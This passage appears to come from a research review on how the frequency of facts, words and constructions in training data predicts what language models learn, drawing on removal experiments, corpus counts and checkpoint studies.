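Even without the documents that contained both names, accuracy was 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always giving the most common answer would achieve. Many of the facts had already appeared in training before the altered stretch, which may partly explain this. Removing every document that mentioned either name did prevent learning, but it meant replacing 17% to 44% of all documents.

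Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained models from scratch to rule out earlier exposure to the facts being tested. They trained one model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. It learned 20.5% of 3,221 facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times. The researchers then removed the sentences that contained both names for each learned fact, and many that contained only one, and trained a new model. Its accuracy was just 3.2 points lower.

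The change in which facts were learned is much larger than that small difference. The new model failed on 261 of the roughly 660 facts that the first had learned, but it must have gained about 160 others. Some of this is probably chance, since the two models were trained on their data in different orders. Sindlinger and colleagues also suggest that removing one answer can help with other questions. For example, a model may correctly choose Prague as the Czech capital once "Warsaw", a strong competitor, has been removed.

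### Verbs at chosen frequencies

Competition between answers also affects grammar. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, studied subject-verb agreement, the rule that makes "the section adds" correct and "the section add" incorrect. They used 2.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia to train BERT, a language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides.

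They chose 60 verbs, removed every sentence containing them, and then put some sentences back. In the first experiment, each verb appeared equally often in the singular and the plural, with between 1 and 10,000 examples of each form. They trained a new model for each of nine frequencies. The error rate fell steadily as the verbs became more common. BERT needed somewhere between 10 and 100 examples of a verb to work out which form was singular and which was plural. (It met each example many times, because it went through the text repeatedly, so this range isn't directly comparable with the exposure counts for biographies.)

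However, BERT did not have to learn the rule separately for each verb. Wei and colleagues took a model trained on unaltered text and tested it on nonsense sentences, in which only the subject indicates the right verb form. The model made errors on 15.6% of subject-verb pairs that had occurred together in training and on 17.6% of pairs that had not. A model that had only memorised pairs would have got half of the new ones wrong.

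To find the source of the errors, the researchers trained small classifiers to predict from BERT's internal activity whether a subject or verb was singular or plural. For rare verbs, the verb classifier was often wrong, and the two classifiers' combined error rate came close to BERT's own. BERT seems to have learned the agreement rule but not which form of a rare verb is singular and which is plural. The rule and the verb therefore have separate exposure counts. The model gets practice with the rule from every verb in the corpus, but it learns that "combats" is singular mostly from sentences that use that verb.

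In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues kept one form of each verb at 100 or 1,000 examples and varied the other from 1 to 10,000. The more common the other form became, the more often BERT chose it wrongly. This time the classifiers could still tell the two forms apart, so BERT had the information to choose correctly but tended to choose the more common form, much like the models that chose the more familiar country.

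In ordinary text, "combat" appears 102 times as often as "combats", partly because it is also a noun. In the nonsense sentences, BERT's error rate was 2.2% when the right form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common. Predicting whether a model will use a word correctly therefore requires the frequency of the word's competitors as well as its own.

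Such imbalances are sometimes useful because they can teach a model which sentences are unacceptable. English speakers accept "the editor was defenestrated by the writer", though few have ever heard it, but reject "one hour was lasted by the meeting". In *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, Leong and Linzen (2024) removed passive sentences with ordinary verbs until these verbs were as rare in the passive as "last", "cost" or "resemble". In other runs, they changed the contexts in which a verb appeared to suggest a different meaning. Frequency and meaning each affected whether a model accepted the passive, but neither explained the whole difference between ordinary verbs and verbs like "last".

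### Learning a rare construction from common ones

A model can also learn something that never appears in its training data. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They found 2,448 examples in a corpus of 100 million words, about one in every 4,700 utterances.

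They trained some models on the full corpus and others on a version without these examples, topped up with other text so that the total stayed the same. In the test, a model had to prefer a correct phrase to four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Removing sentences also changes how common individual words are, so the score for a phrase C corrects for this:

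score(C) = (1/length of C) · log [P_model(C | preceding words) / P_words(C)]

P_words is the probability of the phrase if every word occurred independently at its overall frequency. Random guessing would rate the correct phrase above all four faulty versions 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full corpus did so 70% of the time, and models that had seen no examples still did so 47% of the time.

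The search for examples may have missed a few, but Misra and Mahowald showed that these would hardly matter. They trained models on a corpus in which every example had an ungrammatical word order, like "five beautiful a days". After thousands of exposures to this invented order, the models scored only 37% on it, but they scored about 43% on the real construction, which they had never seen. They did better on the real construction because the rest of English supports it and not the invented order.

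Misra and Mahowald then looked for the source of this support. They removed the construction together with one type of related text at a time:

| Also removed | Number in the corpus | Further effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| Phrases like "a few plums" | 55,373 | Large |
| All plural measures treated as singular, as in "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large |
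| Enough text to make numbers as common as adjectives after "a" or "an" | 571,874 | Large |
| Random text | 571,874 | Small |

Plural measures treated as singular are about 25 times as common as the construction, and they teach the model that a plural amount can act as a single thing. A model can thus learn a skill from few or no direct examples, because it learns the parts from more common text and only has to combine them. Counting only the construction would greatly underestimate how often the model sees text that helps it learn the skill.

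Removing related text had less effect when the training data included the construction. Misra and Mahowald also divided the examples into two halves of 1,224 each and trained models on one half or the other. Models generally learned more from the half with more varied words, even though the number of exposures was the same.

### How far related text can help

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) also reports that removing a construction from the training text has little effect on a model's grammatical judgements. Sindlinger and colleagues found much larger effects with up to 5.6 billion tokens when they removed all the examples they could find of four grammatical phenomena. For three of them, accuracy in the larger runs fell to about chance or below. On words like "anymore", which need a negative context, accuracy dropped from 86% to 54% (chance is 50%).

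The choice of phenomena probably explains much of this disagreement. Sindlinger and colleagues picked phenomena that depend on particular words or rare types of sentence, for which related text offers less help. They also describe *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024), in which models learned how to use invented words from direct examples, but not from sentences that only implied how to use them.

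Even where related text helps, it may not teach everything. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) tested small models on "let alone", as in "he can't walk, let alone run". The models showed some grasp of its grammar but scored 4.9% on a test of its meaning, while GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, scored 94%. So a model may need far more data or capacity to learn what a construction means than its form.

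Misra and Mahowald had to guess which sentences might help. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, instead used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence affects a particular model behaviour. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they found the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon (about 2.5% of their Wikipedia corpus) and trained new models without them. In every case, accuracy fell further than it did after removing similar random sentences, by a median of about 12 points. Removing the sentences chosen for a different phenomenon had almost no effect.

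For five phenomena, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 direct examples, which hurt performance less than removing the indirect ones. The comparison is uneven because they picked the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their influence. The largest drops also tended to come from phenomena that the models had barely learned. Still, the method is a way to estimate use frequency without deciding in advance what counts as relevant.

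Related text can also make a model more likely to make a mistake. English speakers say "she made him laugh" but not "she laughed him". According to one theory, children learn to avoid the second form because they keep hearing the first in situations where either would fit. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) tested this theory in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, using models trained on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers.

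For each of six verbs, Wang, Shi and Misra removed from the training text either all the sentences like "she made him laugh" or the same number of other sentences with that verb, so the verb was equally common in both versions. The theory predicts that models trained on the version that kept "she made him laugh" should give "she laughed him" a lower probability than the other models do, but they gave it a higher one. The researchers suggest that the models learned from verbs like "boil", which allow both "she boiled the water" and "she got the water to boil", to treat one form as evidence for the other. The results favoured the theory, weakly, only when the "made him" pattern was removed for all verbs at once.

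## Corpus counts: which facts finished models know

Retraining a large model for every fact would cost too much, so researchers also count how often facts appear in a finished model's training data and test which ones the model knows. This lets them study thousands of real facts in models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but they can't control what else differs between common and rare facts.

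### Counting a fact in trillions of tokens

The simplest method is to search for an exact phrase. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index that does this for 5 trillion tokens of text. It relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the tokens that follow. All copies of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, so a program can count them by finding the first and last. The index uses 7 bytes per token, about 35 terabytes in total, and a query takes around 30 milliseconds, according to Nik Khah (2026) in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*.

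These counts include only exact matches, so they miss every variation. Nik Khah points out that a curly quotation mark or a moved line break is enough to hide a copy. A search for a 140-word paragraph usually finds nothing, even if the corpus contains many copies of the book. Facts are even harder to count, because a search for "Dante was born in Florence" won't find "the poet's native Florence".

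Searching for names instead of sentences helps, but names are ambiguous. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team. Writers also call the team "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team", and "Buffalo" can also mean a city or an animal. Adding a list of nicknames to the search made the results worse, because the extra false matches outweighed the extra correct ones.

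Entity linking deals with this by using the context to match each name to an entry in a database. For *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran an entity linker on 2.1 terabytes of training text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

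A document can mention Dante and his birthplace without saying that he was born there. Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the documents they had counted as relevant and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some useful information, and 40% contained none. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) is stricter and counts a fact only if both names occur in the same sentence. That should exclude many irrelevant documents, but it also misses facts that are spread over two sentences.

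Entity linkers still miss pronouns and descriptions such as "the team". Gottesman and colleagues added a program that works out what these refer to and annotated all of English Wikipedia, about 3.6 billion tokens. For 66 to 80% of the entities they tested, their method found more correct passages than searching for names. The annotation took five days on eight high-end graphics processors. At that speed, the 3.90 trillion tokens of the OLMo 2 corpus would take the same processors about 15 years, so studies of large models have to use cruder counts.

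### Trivia questions and relevant documents

Kandpal and colleagues compared their counts with models' answers to TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. All the other models they tested showed the same trend.

Accuracy also correlated with the number of documents that mention Dante, and with the number that mention Florence. But both correlations disappeared among questions whose subject and answer appear together in fewer than five documents. The training data therefore has to connect the subject to the answer, even when the subject is famous.

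To test whether questions about obscure things are harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how accurately people answered another set of questions with the relevant text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and so did language models given the right paragraph. Questions about obscure things are evidently not harder to understand, though their answers may still be harder to guess without the text.

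Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a corpus of web pages. They then selected 100 questions from each tenfold range of document counts, deleted all the documents relevant to those questions, and trained a new model on the rest. The two models did about equally badly on questions that originally had few relevant documents, but the new model did much worse on questions that had many.

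This is good evidence that the first model learned its answers from the deleted documents. It is weaker evidence of how accuracy depends on the number of such documents, because the new model saw none of them instead of, say, half. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, and the new model trained for 30% fewer steps. A third model, trained without a random 30% of the text, would have shown how much of the drop came from training on less text.

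Sindlinger and colleagues found a much smaller drop when they removed individual sentences about known facts from Wikipedia. The difference may come from how much context each method removed. Deleting every document that mentions both Dante and Florence also deletes most of the corpus's information about Dante's family, exile and politics, which a model might have used to work out the answer.

### Popularity as a substitute for counts

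The developers of many models keep their training data secret, so researchers need another measure of how common a fact is. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used the monthly page views of a subject's Wikipedia article. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, many of them about obscure subjects, covering 16 types of fact, such as a film's director or a person's occupation.

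The correlation between the logarithm of page views and whether a model answered correctly was about 0.4 for the best GPT-3 model and about 0.1 for an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. Page views are a rough measure of frequency in the training data, which probably lowers these figures. Gottesman and colleagues trained models on annotated Wikipedia so they could compare page views with actual counts. The number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than page views or the number mentioning either one alone.

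Mallen and colleagues also found that larger models did better mainly on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, accuracy was 15% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 16% for one with 20 billion and 19% for GPT-3. Kandpal and colleagues, in contrast, found steady gains from size even on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, but the gains were so small that a model would need 10^18 parameters to match people on those questions.

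The models that Gottesman and colleagues trained, which range from 170 million to 1 billion parameters, are easier to compare because they learned from the same text. The larger models did better on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but little better on rarer ones. This is consistent with what Gu and colleagues found with planted biographies: models learn a fact only if its frequency exceeds a threshold, and that threshold falls as models grow.

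### Common and rare numbers

Frequency also predicts performance on tasks that should not depend on memory. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on simple arithmetic. They counted how often each number appears in its training data and compared accuracy on the most common tenth of numbers with accuracy on the least common tenth. For unit conversions, they counted how often the number appears near the unit. These are the results when the prompt included eight worked examples:

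| Task | Average accuracy | Gap between common and rare |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 43% | 75 points |
| Addition | 90% | 16 points |
| Years to months | 45% | 55 points |
| Decades to years | almost 100% | 0 points |

GPT-J's accuracy when multiplying by 23 differed from its accuracy with 24 by more than 20 points, whereas a model that had fully learned to multiply would do about as well with either. Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times in the training data, so a forecast based on how often 23 appeared would have missed that the model still couldn't multiply by it.

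Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. Part of the gap may arise because small and round numbers, which are common in text, are also easier to multiply. The gap in addition is harder to explain this way, since adding 23 is hardly more difficult than adding 24. Frequency can predict differences in accuracy only while a model still makes mistakes. The gap vanished for converting decades to years, where the model only has to append a zero and got nearly everything right.

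### Larger and more recent models

Newer models still do much worse on rare subjects. In tests reported by *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 75% of questions in TriviaQA but only 32% in PopQA, which covers less famous subjects. OLMo 2 13B scored 69% and 26%. The two sets also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, ran a broader test on 38 models. They asked each model for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, and an automatic system checked whether the references existed and had the right details. They measured frequency by the number of academic works on each topic in OpenAlex, a public catalogue. The counts ranged from 32 for preventing school dropout in rural areas to about 1.2 million for climate change.

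References were better on more common topics for 37 of the 38 models, with a median rank correlation of 0.55. For 16 models from four families, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, Smith and colleagues fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀P + 0.46 · log₁₀S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. On a topic with 10,000 works, the formula gives 0.12 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.62 for one with 405 billion. With a million works on the topic, the smaller model's score rises only to 0.25. Model size accounts for 42% of the variation in quality, and topic frequency for another 18%.

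In this formula, ten times as many parameters help as much as 1,600 times as many works on the topic. For the biographies that Gu and colleagues planted, the equivalent figure was only about 14. This gap probably comes more from how frequency was measured than from the models. Smith and colleagues note that a new paper on a topic mostly adds new facts instead of repeating old ones. Each fact may therefore appear only slightly more often when a topic has 1,000 times as many papers.

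The number of works on a topic also affects how hard the task is. To score well on climate change, a model needs to recall any ten of 1.2 million works, while for rural school dropout it needs ten of 32. Larger topics could therefore get higher scores even if the training data mentioned every work equally often.

Smith and colleagues looked at citation counts for individual papers. The median paper that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Larger models seem to recall lesser-known papers, but part of the difference may arise because they get more references right on narrow topics, where even the best-known papers have few citations.

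### Stored but not recalled

A wrong answer does not prove that a model never learned the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the answer and asked it to continue the text or to answer a question about the next fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. Two asked for the answer in the usual direction and two in reverse, for example asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

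Two of the leading models of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% of them without reasoning first. In such models, storage rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25 points. Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly, with the largest gains on obscure facts and reverse questions.

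The definitions account for some of this contrast. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four questions. The passage may also help a model guess an answer it never memorised, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. All the facts come from Wikipedia, so even the obscure ones may have appeared many times in the training data.

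Results from *Beyond Math and Code* support the same conclusion. After 100 steps of extra training, OLMo 2's score on PopQA rose from 26% to 39%, a gain of more than 1,500 questions. A run this short is unlikely to have taught the model that many new facts. More likely, it already stored many of the answers and became better at producing them, or at giving them in the expected form.

Support for the claim that frequency determines whether a model learns a fact at all therefore depends on how learning is tested. In the largest models, frequency still matters on tests of recall, but it hardly matters on tests of storage for facts in Wikipedia.

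### New facts about familiar names

If frequent names are easier to learn about, a model should also pick up new facts about them more readily. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi tested this in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) by continuing to train three finished models. They chose 100 people and places, some common and some rare in the original training data, and trained the models repeatedly on the latest versions of about 9,000 related Wikipedia articles. After each pass, they asked each model ten questions about each person or place. They counted a name as learned if the average score on its questions was at least 60%.

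The models learned facts about common names within a few passes, then forgot them, and sometimes learned them again. They learned very little about rare names by this standard. The loss fell steadily throughout, even while the models were forgetting facts. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that frequency is the strongest predictor of whether a model acquires or retains new knowledge.

Their average scores give a different picture:

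| Model | Common names, before and at best | Rare names, before and at best | Common and rare, with the right article supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 49%, 56% | 33%, 42% | 64%, 61% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60%, 63% | 44%, 47% | 67%, 70% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 38%, 50% | 22%, 33% | 62%, 58% |

Frequency predicted what the models knew before the extra training much better than how much they gained from it. Before the training, every model scored 16 points higher on common names than on rare ones. The gap nearly closed when the models could read the right article, so the questions about rare names were not much harder. The extra training improved scores for rare names about as much as for common ones, but fewer rare names passed the 60% mark because they started further below it.

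A model can forget only what it has learned, which makes the forgetting of common facts less surprising. Gottesman and colleagues also saw their models both learn and forget frequent facts more often than rare ones. Mousavi and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters rather than the whole network, so the instability they saw may not carry over to ordinary pretraining.

A different test showed no clear link to frequency. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia passages on famous topics with invented ones. The models answered questions about passages they were given, so they didn't need to remember anything. All nine models were still less accurate on the invented versions. OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons before answering, dropped from 81% to 76%.

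If this drop came from the loss of familiar names, it should be largest for passages with the most common names. Tighidet and colleagues used infini-gram to count how often each name appeared in the model's training data, then averaged the counts for each passage. The correlation between this average and the drop in accuracy was −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.03. The estimate is negative where the explanation predicts a positive correlation, though it is also compatible with no relationship.

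This is weak evidence against an effect of frequency on learning. All the topics were famous, so their frequency varied little, and one very common name, such as a country's, can dominate a passage's average. Each passage also had only 12 questions, so the drops are noisy. The test measures reading with familiar names rather than recall. The result is still evidence against the idea that a name's frequency in the training data predicts everything a model does with it.

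### What else changes with frequency

Common facts also tend to be worded in more ways, and *Facts in Stats* (2025) cites earlier work in which more varied paraphrases markedly improved recall. A fact with 10,000 relevant documents may therefore be easier to recall than one with 100 partly because its wording varies more. Gottesman and colleagues found that, among frequent facts, the ones their model got right appeared somewhat more often with both names spelled out, rather than replaced by words like "he" or "the team".

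Common facts also have more related facts from which a model can sometimes infer them, as with Dante's birthplace. Counting documents that contain both names mixes this indirect evidence with direct statements of the fact. This may not matter for a forecast, since both kinds of text help the model, but it does matter for estimating an exposure threshold, because the count includes documents that don't state the fact.

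Guessing can distort the relationship in either direction. Mallen and colleagues found that models often answer with the most common option, such as "red" for a colour, which makes facts with common answers look better learned than they are. Models can also guess a person's nationality from their name. For questions about countries, accuracy was high regardless of popularity, probably because the models could guess the answers for obscure subjects too. Frequency was a better predictor for authors and directors, whose names are hard to guess.

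Comparing two models on the same text removes many of these differences. Nik Khah did this for 747 ordinary sentences from six novels, using OLMo 2 and Pythia, whose training corpora contain different numbers of copies of each sentence. If copies matter, the model trained on more copies of a sentence should have a relatively lower loss on it. Within each novel, the rank correlation was only −0.08 for the models with about 7 billion parameters, so the number of copies explained less than 1% of the variation. Between novels it was −0.94, but that rests on six books, and one family of models may simply be better at predicting Melville's style.

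The weak effect within novels is compatible with models learning planted facts from a few dozen exposures. A sentence with 100 copies in the OLMo 2 corpus appears about once every 39 billion tokens, so a model has plenty of time to forget it between copies. Nik Khah found clear signs of memorisation in famous lines with about 1,200 copies. But such lines are common in both corpora, and people also quote and discuss them, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of fame.

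The same approach would be even harder to use for facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared the number of relevant documents for each trivia question across five corpora and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A fact that is common in one corpus is almost always common in the others, so few facts appear often in one model's training data and hardly at all in another's.

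## Training checkpoints: when words, facts and tasks are learned

Testing a finished model can show whether it knows something but not when it learned it, so researchers also test checkpoints saved during training. Words are the simplest case because they are easy to count, and how often a word appears in the data is nearly the same as how often the skill of using it appears.

### Dating 611 words

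The closest match between frequency and learning time in ordinary text comes from Chang and Bergen. They trained four models of 37 million to 109 million parameters: two transformers and two LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. They tested 611 words from a checklist on which parents mark the words their child says. At about 200 points in training, they measured each word's average surprisal across up to 512 sentences that the models had not trained on.

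The logarithm of a word's frequency explained 91–94% of the variation in the logarithm of its learning time. Adding word length, sentence length, concreteness and part of speech raised this only to 92–95%. The words that all four models learned first, such as "a", "he" and "the", were all among the most common 3%. The words they learned last, such as "giraffe", "popsicle" and "zebra", were all among the rarest 15%.

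Part of this match comes from the test, because a model that knows only word frequencies already passes it for common words. Even without that problem, the result would be better evidence about the order in which words are learned than about how many exposures each word needs. If every word needed the same number of exposures, a word 100 times rarer would take 100 times as long to learn. If it took only ten times as long, frequency could still explain 94% of the variation, but the rarer word would have needed only a tenth as many exposures.

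The other effects were small once frequency was accounted for. All four models learned longer words slightly earlier, perhaps because short words tend to have more meanings. Three of the four learned words later if those words usually appeared in long sentences. The two models that read only from left to right learned nouns and function words (such as "of" and "if") later than verbs and adjectives.

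Chang and Bergen also tested whether a finished model could be used instead of checkpoints to estimate when words were learned. The lowest surprisal a model reached on a word had a correlation of about 0.9 with the word's learning time, but most of this was due to frequency. Removing the effect of frequency from both measures reduced the correlation to between 0.22 and 0.46. A model's lowest surprisal on a word is therefore a poor guide to whether it learned the word earlier or later than the word's frequency would suggest.

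### From single words to longer sequences

Early in training, all four models predicted words by their overall frequency, even where this made their predictions worse. For "lollipop", surprisal rose above the level of random guessing before it fell. The predictions then moved towards bigram probabilities, which depend only on the neighbouring words, and finally away from them. The transformers went through these stages even though they have no built-in preference for the previous word, as an LSTM might because it reads words in sequence.

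Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, *Language model behavioral phases are consistent across architecture, training data, and scale*, for the finding that language models learn shorter word sequences before longer ones. Shorter sequences are simpler, but they also tend to be more common, because a pair of words can never be more common than either word in it. We therefore can't tell from this order alone whether models learn them first because they are simple or because they are frequent.

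### Other definitions of knowing a word

Chang and Bergen measured surprisal only where the word occurs, but a model that has learned "zebra" should also give it a low probability after "she poured some milk into the". Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, compared nine measures of word knowledge, some using contexts in which the word occurs, some using contexts in which it doesn't, and some using both. They calculated surprisal in real contexts, weighted the contexts by the model's own predictions, and compared the model's probabilities with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model.

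They trained small GPT-2 models on three datasets and dated each word by the point at which a measure settled and stopped changing much between checkpoints. These are the shares of the variation in learning time that log frequency explained for models trained on the largest dataset, about 600 million words:

| Measure | Contexts with the word | Contexts without it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal in real contexts | 61% | 6% | 54% |
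| Surprisal, weighted by the model's own predictions | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| Difference from the larger model | 57% | 1% | 29% |

The 61% is about 30 points lower than Chang and Bergen's figure for the same quantity. Ficarra and colleagues suspect that their smaller datasets caused the gap, because learning times were more predictable in models trained on more text. The new dating rule probably contributes to the gap too, since it no longer compares surprisal with random guessing.

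For the two measures at 6% and 1%, all the predictors together explained only 8% and 3%, so the very low figures do not mean that something else sets the learning time. In contexts without the word, surprisal settled late and at almost the same time for all the words that Ficarra and colleagues inspected, which leaves little variation to explain. Frequency therefore predicts fairly well when a model learns where a word belongs, but we can learn almost nothing from these dates about when it learns where the word does not belong.

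### Children need fewer exposures as they grow

For children, log frequency explained only 1% of the variation in when they learn the 611 words, largely because the set mixes different kinds of words. Children hear "if" very often but start to say it late, while "woof" is among their first words. Frequency matters much more within a single class of words. In *From Exposure to Expectation*, Portillo López (2026) compared the ages at which children learn 225 Spanish nouns with how often the nouns occur in speech to children. The rank correlation was −0.59, and frequency and word length together explained 37.5% of the variation. Surprisal from three fully trained language models added at most 1.1 percentage points.

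Models and children learn words in very different orders. None of the nine measures that Ficarra and colleagues tested had a correlation above 0.31 with children's learning times, even in models trained on speech to children.

Children also differ from models in how the number of exposures changes over time. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed repeated vocabulary reports for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, a child gathers evidence about words from speech, and

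odds that the child says a word = c · t^κ / d

Here t is the child's age, d is the difficulty of the word, and c reflects how efficiently the child learns. An hour of speech contributes the same amount to learning at any age if κ is 1, and later hours contribute more if κ is above 1.

The estimates of κ for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. With κ = 10.6, a 10% increase in a child's age multiplies the odds that the child says a given word by 2.7, compared with 1.1 if κ were 1. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, whereas a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo. A model with κ fixed at 1 predicted that children would not learn many of their early words until adolescence.

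Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a child hears by the age of three. He fitted an S-shaped curve to each word's surprisal, plotted against the logarithm of the amount of data. The steepness of this curve corresponds to κ and was close to 1 for most words. He got the same result whether he followed one model through repeated passes over the data or trained separate models on increasingly large samples.

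The total loss showed no acceleration either. If the loss above its floor falls as D^(−β), where D is the amount of data, every doubling of the data removes the same share of what remains. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.37, that share is about 23%. Children, in contrast, removed a growing share of their remaining "loss", which Frank calculated from the words they did not yet say.

A fixed exposure threshold is therefore a far better approximation for these models than for children. It may still be wrong for models, because the steepness of each word's curve does not directly measure whether later words need fewer exposures. Later words could have equally steep curves that start after fewer exposures. Lu and Zhang found a similar pattern with planted biographies. Frank's models were also small and trained on very little text by current standards.

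The figures for children also have a weakness, because parents reported the words their children said, and a child may understand a word long before saying it. Frank acknowledges that some of the acceleration may come from children getting better at speaking.

### When individual tokens are learned

A word has one frequency but appears in both easy and hard contexts, so Wang and colleagues measured when each token was learned in each context. They fitted the S-shaped curve introduced earlier and took its midpoint, t₀, as the learning time. In repeated runs with different random starting points, the loss on a given token dropped at about the same time. They note that Chang, Tu and Bergen also found reproducible learning curves for individual tokens. Learning times therefore depend mostly on the token and the data rather than on chance.

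Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether these separate drops account for the smooth curve of the total loss. They took the following steps:

- They calculated how fast the fitted loss on each token falls at every moment, which gives a short pulse centred on t₀.
- They moved all the pulses to the same centre and averaged them into one standard pulse, g.
- They counted the share of tokens learned at each time, p(t₀).
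- They placed a copy of the standard pulse at every learning time and added the copies up.

The predicted speed at which the total loss falls at time t is then

−dL/dt ≈ ∫ p(t₀) · g(t − t₀) dt₀

The prediction closely matched the measured speed. Most tokens were learned early, and the number learned at each later time fell roughly as a power law, which gave the total loss its shape.

The tests covered more than 110 training runs. One used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, 50 used a 290-million-parameter model and between 1 billion and 35 billion tokens, and 60 used models with about 400 million to 6 billion parameters. The same method worked when Wang and colleagues replaced training steps with the amount of data or the size of the model. But the largest models trained on only 10 billion tokens each, so the results are little evidence of what such models learn late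 in a long run.

The match is partly guaranteed, because curves that fit the individual tokens well must add up to the total loss. But the match also held when every token's own pulse was replaced with the same standard one, which was not guaranteed. The total loss therefore depends mainly on when tokens are learned, and much less on the shape of each drop.

The standard pulse is also hard to reconcile with the simplest frequency rule. In the formula by Nam and colleagues, a rarer skill starts to improve later and takes longer to go from poor to good. Wang and colleagues moved their pulse along the time axis without stretching it, and the reconstruction still worked. Taken literally, this means that loss falls about as fast on tokens learned late as on tokens learned early. One possible reason is that predicting a late token often depends on several skills, most of which the model has already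 learned.

### Frequency and context length

Wang and colleagues examined two possible reasons why some tokens have earlier learning times than others. They grouped tokens by their frequency in the corpus and found that average learning time fell strongly as frequency rose. They also measured how much preceding text the model needed to reach 90% of its full performance on each token. Average learning time rose with the amount of text needed, through the group of tokens that required more than 256 tokens of context.

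Because they grouped the tokens by one property at a time, either trend could be a side effect of the other. Take a made-up model that learns every token with a short context after 10 billion training tokens and every token with a long context after 100 billion, regardless of frequency:

| | Share with a short context | Share with a long context | Average learning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tokens | 80% | 20% | 28 billion |
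| Rare tokens | 20% | 80% | 82 billion |

The averages make it look as if rarity almost triples learning time, although frequency has no effect in this example. Conversely, if only frequency mattered, tokens with long contexts would still seem harder, because more of them are rare. To separate the two effects, one would have to compare common and rare tokens that need the same amount of context, or include both properties in one regression.

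A token's overall frequency can also differ greatly from the frequency of the skill needed to predict it. "Paris" is a common token, but the model may need a rare fact to predict it after "The treaty that ended the American War of Independence was signed in". Averaging over all appearances of "Paris" mixes this case with many easier ones.

Learning times also differed between kinds of text. On average, tokens in books, papers and general web pages were learned first, followed by those in mathematics and factual text, and then those in reasoning exercises, questions and answers, and code. Reasoning and code may be learned later because they are harder, but also because they may contain patterns that are rare in the rest of the data. These averages can't be used to separate the two explanations.

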